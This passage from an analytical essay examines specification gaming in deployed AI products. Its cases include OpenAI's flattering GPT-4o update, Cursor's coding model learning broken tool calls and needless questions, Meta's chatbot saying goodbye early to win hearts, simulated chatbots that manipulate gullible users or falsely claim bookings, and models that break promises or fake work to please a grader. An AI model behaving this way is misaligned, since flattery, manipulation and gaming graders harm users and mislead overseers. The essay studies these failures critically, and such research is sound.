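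These documents show that OpenAI wanted more users, but not that it wanted them whether or not the product helped them, since companies that make useful things also want customers. Most of the items on Altman's list would improve a chatbot for anybody. Personalisation is the ambiguous item, because a chatbot that knows its user better can help him more or flatter him more precisely. Turley's complaint is more awkward for the company because it concerned the version that OpenAI had made safer for vulnerable users. Growth and protection therefore seem to have conflicted, and growth had an explicit numerical target. But Turley wrote his memo in the autumn of 2025, half a year after the GPT-4o update, so it is weak evidence of OpenAI's aims in April.

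OpenAI has described its aims differently to customers. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company wrote that it did not aim to hold people's attention. It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. It also said it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because that showed ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries this defence in almost the same words, and they report that the company calls its aim "healthy engagement".

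This defence undercuts the sceptic's argument. If OpenAI tracks whether users return because returning shows that the product is useful, then usefulness is the aim and the return rate is a proxy for it. The word "healthy" also implies that there is engagement the company doesn't want, and a return rate can't distinguish it from the engagement the company does want. If OpenAI is sincere, its specification and its intention differ, and that gap can be exploited. If it is insincere, the sceptic may be right that nothing was gamed, but the company has misled its customers about what the product is for.

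Research that OpenAI took part in gives some reason to doubt that users' return shows usefulness. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people recruited to use the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. That doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because people who are already struggling may turn to a chatbot more. Heavy use is also not the same as coming back the next day. Still, a company can't assume that more use means more benefit.

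The last kind of evidence is how OpenAI responded when the product fell short. After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and said it had not intended this. It also promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. This response suggests that OpenAI didn't want a model that flattered users. But OpenAI withdrew the update amid public ridicule, and a company that cared only about its reputation and subscribers would have done the same.

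OpenAI's conduct in calmer periods is more informative. It released GPT-5 as a less validating default and some users disliked it for that, so the company gave up some goodwill for its stated aim. Then, in mid-October, Altman said the company had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues, and OpenAI let customers choose a friendlier personality. Turley's Code Orange came the same month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries conclude that OpenAI is looking for the setting that attracts more users without sending them spiralling. That mixed intention fits the evidence better than a desire only to bring users back, and better than the company's own claim that users coming back is merely a sign of usefulness.

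OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) cites a commitment in the company's rules to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This promise is firmer than the one of August 2025, but its value depends on whether the company can distinguish beneficial from non-beneficial time, the same problem that "healthy engagement" raised.

### Engagement as the declared aim

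The sceptic's argument works better for Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wrote that engagement and entertainment were the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot. They said that companies often aim to raise retention, the share of users still active a given number of days after their first conversation.

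The researchers started with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, and fine-tuned it on novels and other literature because ordinary conversational data had made it bland. They then trained a smaller reward model to predict whether a user would find a response engaging. They took most of the labels from users' behaviour rather than from paid judges. In one scheme a response counted as engaging if the user carried on talking, and in another if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different response. At each turn, the system generated four responses and chose the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-n selection.

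The researchers tested each reward model on live users, randomly assigning them to the chatbot with or without the model. They then compared the average number of messages users sent per session over the next twelve hours or more. A version that beat the previous best on this measure went on to a thirty-day retention test with at least 10,000 new users in each group. A further thirty-day experiment compared three reward models with the plain chatbot, which is the baseline for the changes below.

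| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for another response | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another response | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Every version raised both conversation length and retention above the reference version. Each was therefore an improvement by the company's stated aims, and none counts as hacking under the test that Laidlaw and colleagues propose.

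Even so, within the declared aim, the reward model that prolonged conversations most raised retention least, by less than half as much as the best version. The retention figures have stated margins of about ±4.5 points, so this difference is unlikely to be noise, although the other two versions are too close to rank with confidence. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, length and retention are a hackable pair relative to these versions. Chai's normal procedure was vulnerable to this problem because a version had to set a record for length before it was tested for retention. If the "continues" version had held the record, strictly applying that rule would have kept the version that retained the most users from being tested for retention.

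Explicit approval was also a poor guide. Users gave four stars, the top rating, to 84 per cent of the messages they rated, and a reward model trained to predict that rating had no clear effect on conversation length. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper from Chai, said that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest". The researchers turned to the average time spent per visiting user, which they also called a proxy, reasoning that high-quality conversations keep people for longer. So even here, the people who set the specification intended something beyond the metric.

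Users may see the Chai experiments differently. A person who opens the app for an evening's entertainment and stays longer has probably got what he came for. A lonely person who befriends a chatbot and then sees less of his human friends may not have, and conversation length, ratings and retention would not distinguish the two cases. Irvine and colleagues offer no evidence on whether this happened. If it did, Gabriel and colleagues' charge that the product favours its developer at the user's expense would apply. It would still be a stretch to say that the chatbot had gamed Chai's specification, because the researchers had set out to entertain people and keep them using the app. The sceptic is right in this case, and any fault lies mainly in the researchers' aim.

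### Changing the intention afterwards

Whether the GPT-4o case counts as specification gaming depends much more on whose intention one chooses. If the intention is the published rule on sycophancy, HH scored well but missed the intended outcome, which is specification gaming at least on the broad reading. If the intention was to raise the return rate, HH succeeded in the test. The two verdicts are closer after the launch, because nobody on the product team can have wanted a version that OpenAI had to withdraw within days.

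If whether a behaviour counts as gaming depends on intention, a company might be able to reclassify it by changing what it says it intended. OpenAI's stated practice would allow this. It treats conflicts between trained behaviour and its Model Spec as serious bugs, and resolves them by adjusting either the behaviour or the Model Spec. Changing the specification is often sensible, because an unexpected result can reveal that a rule was wrong. But a company could also delete its rule against sycophancy and then report that its sycophantic model fully complies with the specification.

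If the intention is fixed at the date of the release, a company cannot excuse the release by revising its specification later. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* similarly told the assistant to follow the version it was trained on and to ignore later ones unless instructed otherwise. By the same principle, the April update broke the April rule, whatever OpenAI writes afterwards. The October edition (2025) added a commitment not to allow the use of OpenAI's models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. That commitment applies to the versions that came after it, and it would be unfair to hold HH to it.

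A fixed date must still allow for honest discovery. The definition in *MONA* handles this well, because AlphaGo's designers would have wanted Move 37 if they had understood it in advance, whereas OpenAI had a rule against what HH did. But the company supplies much of the evidence about what it would have wanted, and it has an interest in the answer.

That interest can also run opposite to the sceptic's worry, since a company that knowingly put growth ahead of candour gains by claiming afterwards that it only meant to help and that something went wrong in training. So OpenAI's explanations of May and August 2025 are weaker evidence of its intention than the rule it had published before the launch. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back presented risks, and that some harm to users "was not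 only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A company can still expect some flattery without intending it, and sincerely regret it. But if OpenAI released another version like HH based on the same numbers, after publishing its account of the first, it would be much harder to believe that the flattery was unintended.

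## The model as the one that games

Engineers who run product loops sometimes write as if the models themselves had exploited the specification, which the narrow reading requires. Engineers at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, wrote that their model had "figured out" how to avoid bad scores during training. This could mean that the model understood the scoring and worked around it, or it could be a loose way of saying that training had strengthened a habit that happened to score well.

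The claim that the model itself is gaming can rest on any of three standards. The production standard requires only that the model's weights produce the behaviour. The cue standard requires the behaviour to depend on features that predict the score, such as a kind of user who rewards the behaviour or a phrase that tends to earn a good rating. The aim standard requires the model to represent the score, or whatever assigns it, and act to raise the score.

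Suppose the invented chatbot tutor often stops an explanation before the last step, and learners come back the next day for the rest. Its weights produce the unfinished explanations, so it meets the production standard. But almost anything a chatbot writes meets that standard, including unfinished explanations that an employee ordered in the system prompt. The tutor would meet the cue standard if it stopped early mainly with learners who tend to come back, and finished the explanation for everyone else. To meet the aim standard, it would need something like a belief about what the company counts. A tutor that met this standard would start finishing its explanations if it came to believe that the company now counted exam results.

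### Learning to avoid a bad score

Cursor updates Composer, its coding model, by something close to online learning. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, from users' sessions with the current version. It turns the users' responses into reward signals, adjusts the weights and tests the new version. If the tests show no significant regression, it releases that version, and it can do this several times a day. Cursor keeps the cycle short so that each update can learn from data that the current version produced. The engineers warn that learning from an older version's data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

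Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format that the editor carries out. At first, Cursor discarded every training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call, even if the failure annoyed the user.

In an invented example, a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and a broken call earns 0. On tasks where Composer succeeds three times in ten, a proper attempt earns −0.4 on average, so breaking the call scores better. On tasks where it succeeds eight times in ten, a proper attempt earns 0.6 on average, more than a broken call would. The highest-scoring policy is to break the call only on tasks Composer would probably fail, which is the pattern Jackson and colleagues reported.

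Discarded examples don't update the model, so training can't have rewarded broken tool calls directly. More likely, failed attempts at hard tasks made proper tool calls less probable on such tasks. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so the alternatives became more probable, and no penalty made broken calls less probable again. The engineers don't describe the update in this detail, but if it worked this way, the habit could have developed without the model planning to cheat. Cursor's fix was to count broken calls as negative examples.

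Composer's other exploit, asking too many clarifying questions, was harder to recognise because Cursor does want it to ask when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward came from the edits that Composer made to users' code, and it learned to avoid the penalty for bad edits by answering risky requests with questions instead. Because of a quirk in the reward function, which the engineers don't explain, this incentive never reversed when the questions became excessive. Without a repair, Composer would have made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

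If the engineers' description is accurate, both habits meet the cue standard, because Composer's behaviour followed features that predicted a bad score. It made broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail and asked questions when an edit was risky. Outsiders can't check this, because Cursor published a chart of the editing rate over time but no figures that separate easy tasks from hard ones.

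In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's codebase rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and latency fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The figure for lasting edits would also be a flawed measure if Cursor calculates it as a share of all edits made. For example, 80 of 100 requests might be easy and 20 risky, with users keeping 90 per cent of the easy edits and 40 per cent of the risky ones. A model that attempts everything makes 100 edits, and users keep 80. A model that meets every risky request with a question makes 80 edits, and users keep 72. The rate rises from 80 to 90 per cent, although users end up with eight fewer edits they want. Cursor's improvement need not have come about this way, but a test on such a metric would have favoured a model that asked needless questions.

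The engineers are nonetheless confident about learning from real users. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, optimising it "by definition, leads to a better model". This is true, but it assumes the hard part, which is getting the reward right. Before the repairs, the reward did not capture what users wanted, and optimising it produced broken tool calls. The reward would also have to be right about behaviour that no version of the model has yet shown, because further training may produce it. And Cursor usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but what a programmer wants in that hour may differ from what he wants six months later, when he has to maintain the code.

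Cursor makes a better point when it describes each attempted hack as a kind of bug report. People trying to get work done do complain, and simulated users may not. But Cursor was discarding the examples in which users had met a broken tool call, and it credits its own monitoring, not complaints, with exposing the needless questions. Monitoring works in simulated training too. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. Staff saw the model leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments, or using no tool but the terminal, and they added rewards to correct such habits. Cursor doesn't say what had encouraged either habit, so neither is a clear case of gaming.

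### Cues that predict a reward

Meta ran a more controlled experiment on its Meta AI chatbot, whose users can attach a heart emoji to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts as their signal because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, changing only the weight on predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

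| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

Users give a heart to about one reply in a thousand, so a 28 per cent rise means roughly 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The smaller gain is barely distinguishable from chance.

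The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it wished him a fantastic day and kept saying goodbye. Han and colleagues found the likely cause in their training data, where replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart. People often give a heart as a conversation closes, and many of those users were presumably content and leaving anyway. Farewells therefore tended to accompany satisfying conversations, and the model learned to say goodbye early.

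The researchers report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but it appears from their figures to have begun sooner. The share of replies containing "bye" had already almost tripled in the moderate version. Both optimised versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In the appendix's comparison of the moderate version with the baseline, one reply answers a greeting by saying how nice the chat has been. The researchers call such replies "reward-hacky".

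But the farewells explain little of the rise in hearts. The share of replies containing "bye" was about two percentage points higher in the aggressive version than in the baseline. If these extra farewells received hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for only two or three of the 28 points. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone, which the researchers call the most visible change, and the largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Cheerfulness is much less clearly gaming, since some users may have wanted it. But a separate reward model, trained on paid annotators' preferences, scored the aggressive version 16 per cent lower for helpfulness. The scale of such scores is arbitrary, so the percentage is a poor measure of how much users lost.

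Because the three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, the experiment is good evidence that rewarding hearts caused the extra farewells. The model also repeated them most when a user's message was unclear or contained no instruction, which meets the cue standard. The farewells are also hard to explain as something Meta secretly wanted, since a company that hopes for more engagement has no reason to build a chatbot that keeps ending the conversation.

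A cue can also identify a particular kind of person. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this danger with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), before Meta and Cursor had described their experience with live users. In one therapy-like setting, a user described a temptation such as drug use and a chatbot replied. The chatbot was a small Llama 3 model (eight billion parameters), and another language model played the users and rated the replies. Some users rewarded sound advice and others rewarded encouragement to give in. The researchers trained the chatbot on the ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version and repeated the process.

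Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and to advise nearly everyone else properly. The researchers also showed the trained model two users who differed only in the character traits described in its input, and it encouraged the one whose traits suggested gullibility. The targeting persisted when the descriptions no longer called these users gullible. This experiment meets the cue standard more clearly than the others, because the model's behaviour changed when the researchers changed the cue and kept the rest of the conversation nearly the same.

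The researchers tried to fix the problem, with mixed results. In a second setting, a booking tool failed and the chatbot learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip instead. In the therapy setting, adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't detect the change in the chatbot's behavior.

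These results depend on how realistic the simulated users are. Williams and colleagues concede that they had no real users, but argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real people give feedback in this way. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are also small by today's standards. They cite a study with human participants from the same period, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback taught models to mislead people about whether answers were correct. Meta's later experiment involved real users but wasn't a replication. Its largest gains came in relationship support and companionship, which are close to the therapy setting. But Han and colleagues reported averages for each kind of use, and harm to 2 per cent of users could easily go unnoticed in an average.

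### Acting on a belief about the score

A model can follow cues that predict its score without representing the score at all. The AI researcher Alex Turner has argued that reward is not the optimisation target, a thesis that *Two notions of a goal* discusses. He notes that in common training methods the reward changes the model's weights but need not appear anywhere in the model's own processing. If people reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations got the rubbish there, and those are more likely to concern rubbish than reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their goal. So a model that training selected for high scores isn't necessarily trying to get them.

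If Turner is right, reading "figured out" literally requires further evidence. Failed attempts at hard tasks could make broken tool calls more common in Composer even if nothing in the model represented the reward. The same applies to the engineers' remark that Composer asked questions "recognizing" that it wouldn't be punished for code it hadn't written. They quote no reasoning from the model and describe no test that would distinguish recognition from habit.

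One objection is that Turner's argument covers too few systems. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, relays the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some algorithms predict the reward of each possible action and choose the highest, so reward is close to literally their target. But Turner was writing about policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model's weights directly, and Cursor used a method of this kind for Composer 2. If its live updates work the same way, this objection doesn't support the literal reading of "figured out".

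*Two notions of a goal* suggests another reply. Training optimises an agent, and the agent optimises its actions. After training stops, only the second process continues, whereas in a continual learner both happen at once. Composer is somewhere in between. Over a day, the model and its updates together adapt to raise the score. But each released version has fixed weights, so anything it does in a session comes from what earlier updates left in them. If Composer is treated as a continual learner, it is more reasonable to say that it "figured out" the scoring, but "it" then includes Cursor's updating process as well as the model.

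A third reply is that language models are trained on text about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so some of their responses may already involve reasoning about a grader. If that reasoning leads to higher scores, training can strengthen it. Turner has since accepted this point, though he still doubts that ordinary training will produce a model that pursues reward above all else.

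Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model acts on its beliefs about a grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they could either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the task. The more the copies' behaviour differs, the more it depends on what the model believes the grader rewards.

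The researchers applied the test to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. A version from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents had described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they had described one that rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. The late version meets the aim standard, and the comparison suggests that training increased its sensitivity to the grader. But both versions came from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, and that run was not a product loop. The result also doesn't show that o3 valued reward for its own sake, which is Turner's main doubt. The aim standard doesn't require that, because a model can pursue a score as a means to something else.

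A model's account of its own reasons is weaker evidence. Williams and colleagues gave their trained chatbot a private scratchpad to reason in before it replied. In its notes, the chatbot often showed a readiness to manipulate users, but it almost always justified this as good for the user. That justification doesn't show that the model was aiming for a thumbs-up. The researchers compared these notes to motivated reasoning in people and cautioned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer. Their experiment therefore doesn't establish that the chatbot met the aim standard.

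Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested finished models, with weights that stayed fixed during the test. In their customer-service setting, a model answers questions for a software company and is instructed to end by giving the customer a link for rating its performance. Another model plays either a friendly, satisfied customer or a rude, dissatisfied one. The researchers measure gaming by comparing how often the tested model leaves out the link with each customer. If it left out the link in 35 per cent of the hostile conversations and 10 per cent of the friendly ones, its rate of gaming would be 25 per cent. Across all eight settings, Grok 4 gamed most often and two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, least. The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the later model gamed more in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent.

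A model that withholds the link from angry customers behaves as if it were aiming for good ratings, but the omissions could have other causes. One is tact, since a human employee might not ask a furious customer for feedback either. Another is the company's ten-message limit, because a hostile customer may be more likely to keep arguing until the limit ends the conversation, before the model has given the link. The setting can therefore show that a model responds to a customer's anger, which predicts a bad rating, but it can't show by itself that the model is aiming for good ratings.

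Their data-entry setting comes closer to the aim standard. The model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty, and its instructions said a scoring program would later check its work. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the program, which checked little more than the format and length of the answers, and then invented a summary that would pass. A single run can't show whether the model would have reported the missing article under a stricter rule, which is the kind of comparison Højmark and colleagues made.

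### What the flattering GPT-4o shows

HH, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, meets the production standard, because its weights produced the flattery.

It probably meets the cue standard as well. A model trained partly on thumbs ratings, as HH was, can learn to flatter because flattery predicts approval, much as Meta's model learned to say goodbye because farewells predicted hearts. The evidence is weaker than for Meta's model, because Han and colleagues trained otherwise identical versions with and without the reward for hearts, while OpenAI has published no such comparison. OpenAI also has not shown whether HH flattered some people more than others, which it could have tested with pairs of almost identical users like those Williams and colleagues constructed.

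No public evidence suggests that HH represented its users' ratings and tried to raise them. Højmark and colleagues point out that in ordinary chat a model may rely on rules of thumb about what satisfies users, yet reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training. HH's flattery could easily have been such a rule of thumb. OpenAI's critics go beyond the evidence when they describe it as a scheme by the model to win approval.

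Defenders of the narrow reading still have to choose among the standards. The production standard is too weak, since it would count the tutor as gaming for obeying an instruction in its system prompt. The aim standard is too strong, since it would exclude classic cases such as the robot arm that flipped the red block. The cue standard fits the established examples best. If defenders adopt it, they should accept Composer's broken tool calls and Meta's needless farewells as gaming by an AI system, and probably HH's flattery too. But even a full account of what HH had learned would not explain why OpenAI released HH rather than one of the many other versions its engineers had built.

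## The training and selection process as the one that games

Training put the flattery into HH's weights, but HH was one of many versions, and it reached the public because it did well in a test on users. A rule that repeatedly keeps whatever scores well is a kind of search, even if an A/B test followed by a launch gate hardly looks like AI. Such a search can exploit a specification without anyone involved intending it.

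The online post that warned about A/B testing and user retention compares the launch gate to reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1. If a model's response earns 1, training makes that response more likely, and if it earns 0, nothing changes. Similarly, a company keeps an update if the metrics rise and drops it if they don't. The post also compares the gate to evolution: if the updates were random, A/B testing would be an evolutionary algorithm in which only the changes that raise retention survive.

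The comparison with reinforcement learning is looser, because a reinforcement learning algorithm works out how to change the weights, while a gate only accepts or rejects a change that somebody has already made. The post also concedes that the gate is a weak optimiser and that A/B testing had probably not shaped models much by the time of writing. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information per proposed update. Picking the best of five versions carries about 2.3 bits, whereas reinforcement learning can score millions of responses in one round of training.

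But one bit can have a large effect when the versions are very different. In April 2025, a single decision determined whether hundreds of millions of people got HH or kept the previous version.

### Choosing the best of five

A small calculation shows how selection alone can make a product worse. Suppose a company tests five candidate versions and ships the one with the highest score on a metric, M = V + A. V is how much more useful the candidate is than the version already in use, and A is how much more people like it for reasons unrelated to usefulness, such as flattery. V and A are independent, and each is normally distributed across candidates with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average candidate matches the current version on both.

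The variance of M is 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of five draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is about 1.64. Since usefulness and appeal vary equally and the test doesn't separate them, each contributes half of that, or about 0.82.

If appeal does no harm, users gain 0.82. But if each unit of flattery does 1.5 times as much harm as a unit of usefulness does good, the value the company intends is V − 1.5A, and its expected change is 0.82 − 1.23, or −0.41. The metric has risen by 1.64 and the product has got worse, although nobody built a candidate to be flattering.

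| Candidates and variance of appeal | Winner's metric | Part due to appeal | Change in intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 candidates, variance 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 5 candidates, variance 1 | 1.64 | 0.82 | −0.41 |
| 20 candidates, variance 1 | 2.64 | 1.32 | −0.66 |
| 5 candidates, variance 1, ten rounds | 16.4 | 8.2 | −4.1 |
| 5 candidates, variance 4 | 2.60 | 2.08 | −2.60 |
| 5 candidates, variance 0.25 | 1.30 | 0.26 | +0.65 |

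Testing more candidates makes the loss bigger but can't turn a gain into a loss. If v and a are the variances of usefulness and appeal, and c is the harm done by a unit of appeal, the expected change in intended value is

k × (v − c·a) / √(v + a).

Only k depends on the number of candidates, and it is 0.56 for two, 1.16 for five and 1.87 for twenty. Users gain if v is larger than c·a and lose if it is smaller. If c is 1.5 and v is 1, selection harms users once a, the variance of appeal, exceeds two thirds. So a team could make the same gate safer without changing the metric by building candidates that differ mostly in usefulness.

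Many rounds of selection have more effect than one large round. If engineers build each new batch from the last winner, the gains and losses add up. Ten rounds of five candidates raise the metric by 16.4, while one round of fifty raises it by 3.2. This assumes that appeal can keep increasing, which can't be true forever, since people eventually notice that they are being flattered.

Noise in real tests weakens selection but doesn't change its direction. Adding random error with a variance of 2 to each score reduces the expected loss from 0.41 to 0.29. Training on the same kind of signal increases the loss. If training has already given the average candidate an appeal of 0.5, the winner scores 2.14 and the loss grows to 1.16. This may have happened with HH, because OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train and to test it.

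The numbers are invented, and the result depends on c. With equal variances, any c below 1 leaves users better off. Nobody has published an estimate of c for a chatbot, and it surely differs between someone asking for a recipe and someone in a manic episode. The calculation shows that a gate can satisfy a specification and miss the intended outcome even when no candidate or employee is trying to cause that.

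### Search without anyone aiming

Researchers who use evolutionary algorithms have long known about this kind of failure. Their programs copy candidate solutions with small random changes, score the copies with a fitness function, and use the best to produce the next generation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of such programs surprising the people who ran them. One of its four categories is misspecified fitness functions, where evolution reveals that what experimenters asked for differs from what they thought they were asking for.

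Lehman and colleagues give the example of breeding a walking robot by scoring how far each candidate gets before it falls. Under that score, a controller that throws the body forward in a long dive would leave more descendants than one that manages two careful steps. The diving controller has no access to its score and doesn't learn. It has one way of moving, which the program either copies or discards. Lehman and colleagues point out that evolution also lacks foresight and intentionality.

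AI researchers nonetheless treat these cases as part of the same family. Dharna and colleagues present their collection as a sequel to this one. That is awkward for anyone who holds the narrow reading and uses the cue standard to decide what counts as exploiting, because a controller that always dives isn't responding to any feature that predicts a good score. They would have to say either that cases like this are not specification gaming or that the search did the gaming.

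An A/B programme, in which a company runs one test after another, is arguably the same kind of process as digital evolution. Lehman and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that evolution occurs wherever there is replication, variation and differential fitness. A product loop has all three, since engineers start from the current version, change it in several ways and keep what scores well. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a paper on A/B testing at Microsoft, lists "fitness function" as a synonym for the metric that decides an experiment. People make the final choice in a product loop, but horse breeders also choose which animals to breed, so this isn't a decisive difference.

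Foresight is a better candidate for a difference between evolution and product development, since mutations are blind and engineers have reasons for the changes they propose. But those reasons are a poor guide to what will work. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metrics they were designed to improve. They also cite the writer Jim Manzi's figure that about 10 per cent of the roughly 12,000 experiments Google ran in 2009 led to business changes. When most ideas fail, what the product becomes depends heavily on which changes pass the test.

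Still, an engineer, unlike a mutation, can know in advance that a change will bring people back by flattering them. If somebody did know, it would be odd to blame the search. An A/B programme also runs for far fewer generations than a typical evolutionary algorithm. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. A few rounds of selection can preserve a crude exploit such as flattery if training happens to produce one, but they could hardly build an intricate one step by step.

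### A bug that won its test

Kohavi and colleagues describe a case from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which the variation was accidental. A bug in an experiment gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent, and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. Bing's top-level goals included its share of all search queries and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a large improvement when judged by the metrics.

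The explanation is simple once the number of queries is split into its parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session begins with a query and ends after half an hour without activity. People whose first search failed tried again, which raised the number of queries per session. They also clicked on more adverts, because the adverts looked relevant next to the bad results.

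For example, a person might have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries in total. The bug raises this to 2.2 queries per session and 22 in total, a gain of 10 per cent. If the person later gets fed up and has only 8 sessions a month, the total falls to 17.6, 12 per cent below where it started. A test that ends before habits change records only the gain. No test of this design can show that the service is losing users altogether, because the experimenters fix the number of users in each group.

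Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend against judging search experiments by queries alone. Queries per session should fall, as long as people finish what they came to do. They recommend raising sessions per user, since satisfied people come back more often. Bing made sessions per user a key component of the metric it used to judge experiments.

No component of Bing had learned to frustrate people. Microsoft recognised the bug, so nothing gamed the search engine's metrics in the end. The case still shows that the metrics were hackable, and that an approval process that relied on them would have passed a change with no merit.

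Bing's repair may not work for chatbots. Sessions per user is a fairly reliable measure of whether a search engine is useful, because people who can't find anything have little reason to return, but people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them. The metric is close to the return rate that OpenAI was tracking when it released HH.

### Adding a selection loop

Selection can also bring out behaviour that the underlying training did not. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a simple learner plays each round against its own previous move. Whatever that move was, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. Always defecting therefore earns −0.5 per round, compared with 0 for always cooperating.

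The researchers designed the learner to optimize only for the current round, so it should defect. It stood in for a system that shouldn't try to change its surroundings, such as a news recommender that should predict what readers like without reshaping their tastes to make prediction easier. Under ordinary training, the learner almost always defected, as intended.

They then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many learners in parallel, and at regular intervals it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly adjusts the copies' training settings. The reward stayed the same, but with large populations the learners now often cooperated. A learner that had cooperated in the previous round earned more in the round that the outer loop scored, so the outer loop copied it. Larger populations and shorter intervals between copying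 both made cooperation more common, much as extra candidates and rounds increase the loss in the five-candidate calculation.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, judged by how accurately it predicted clicks. Adding the outer loop to a population of 20 recommenders made them accurate sooner, but also made readers' interests drift faster and further and the mix of readers change more quickly. The additional drift appeared only in recommenders more than 60 per cent accurate. The researchers acknowledge that they built the simulation so that showing readers an article changed what they liked. The experiment is evidence that selection can accelerate such an effect where it exists, but it does not measure how large the effect is in real feeds.

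An outer loop is not always necessary, either. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward of each action, kept cooperating in three of five runs without one. But in most of the experiments, the same learner with the same reward behaved differently when an outer loop selected the best performers. Krueger and colleagues conclude that a performance metric is an incomplete specification, because it defines the ends while the choice of learning algorithm helps determine the means.

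A chatbot company could, without noticing, select for models that make users dependent on them. Suppose it trains a model on ratings of single replies, which don't reward making a user dependent by the next week. If the company then chooses among versions by seven-day return rate, that choice does reward dependence, and an audit of the training reward would not reveal the problem.

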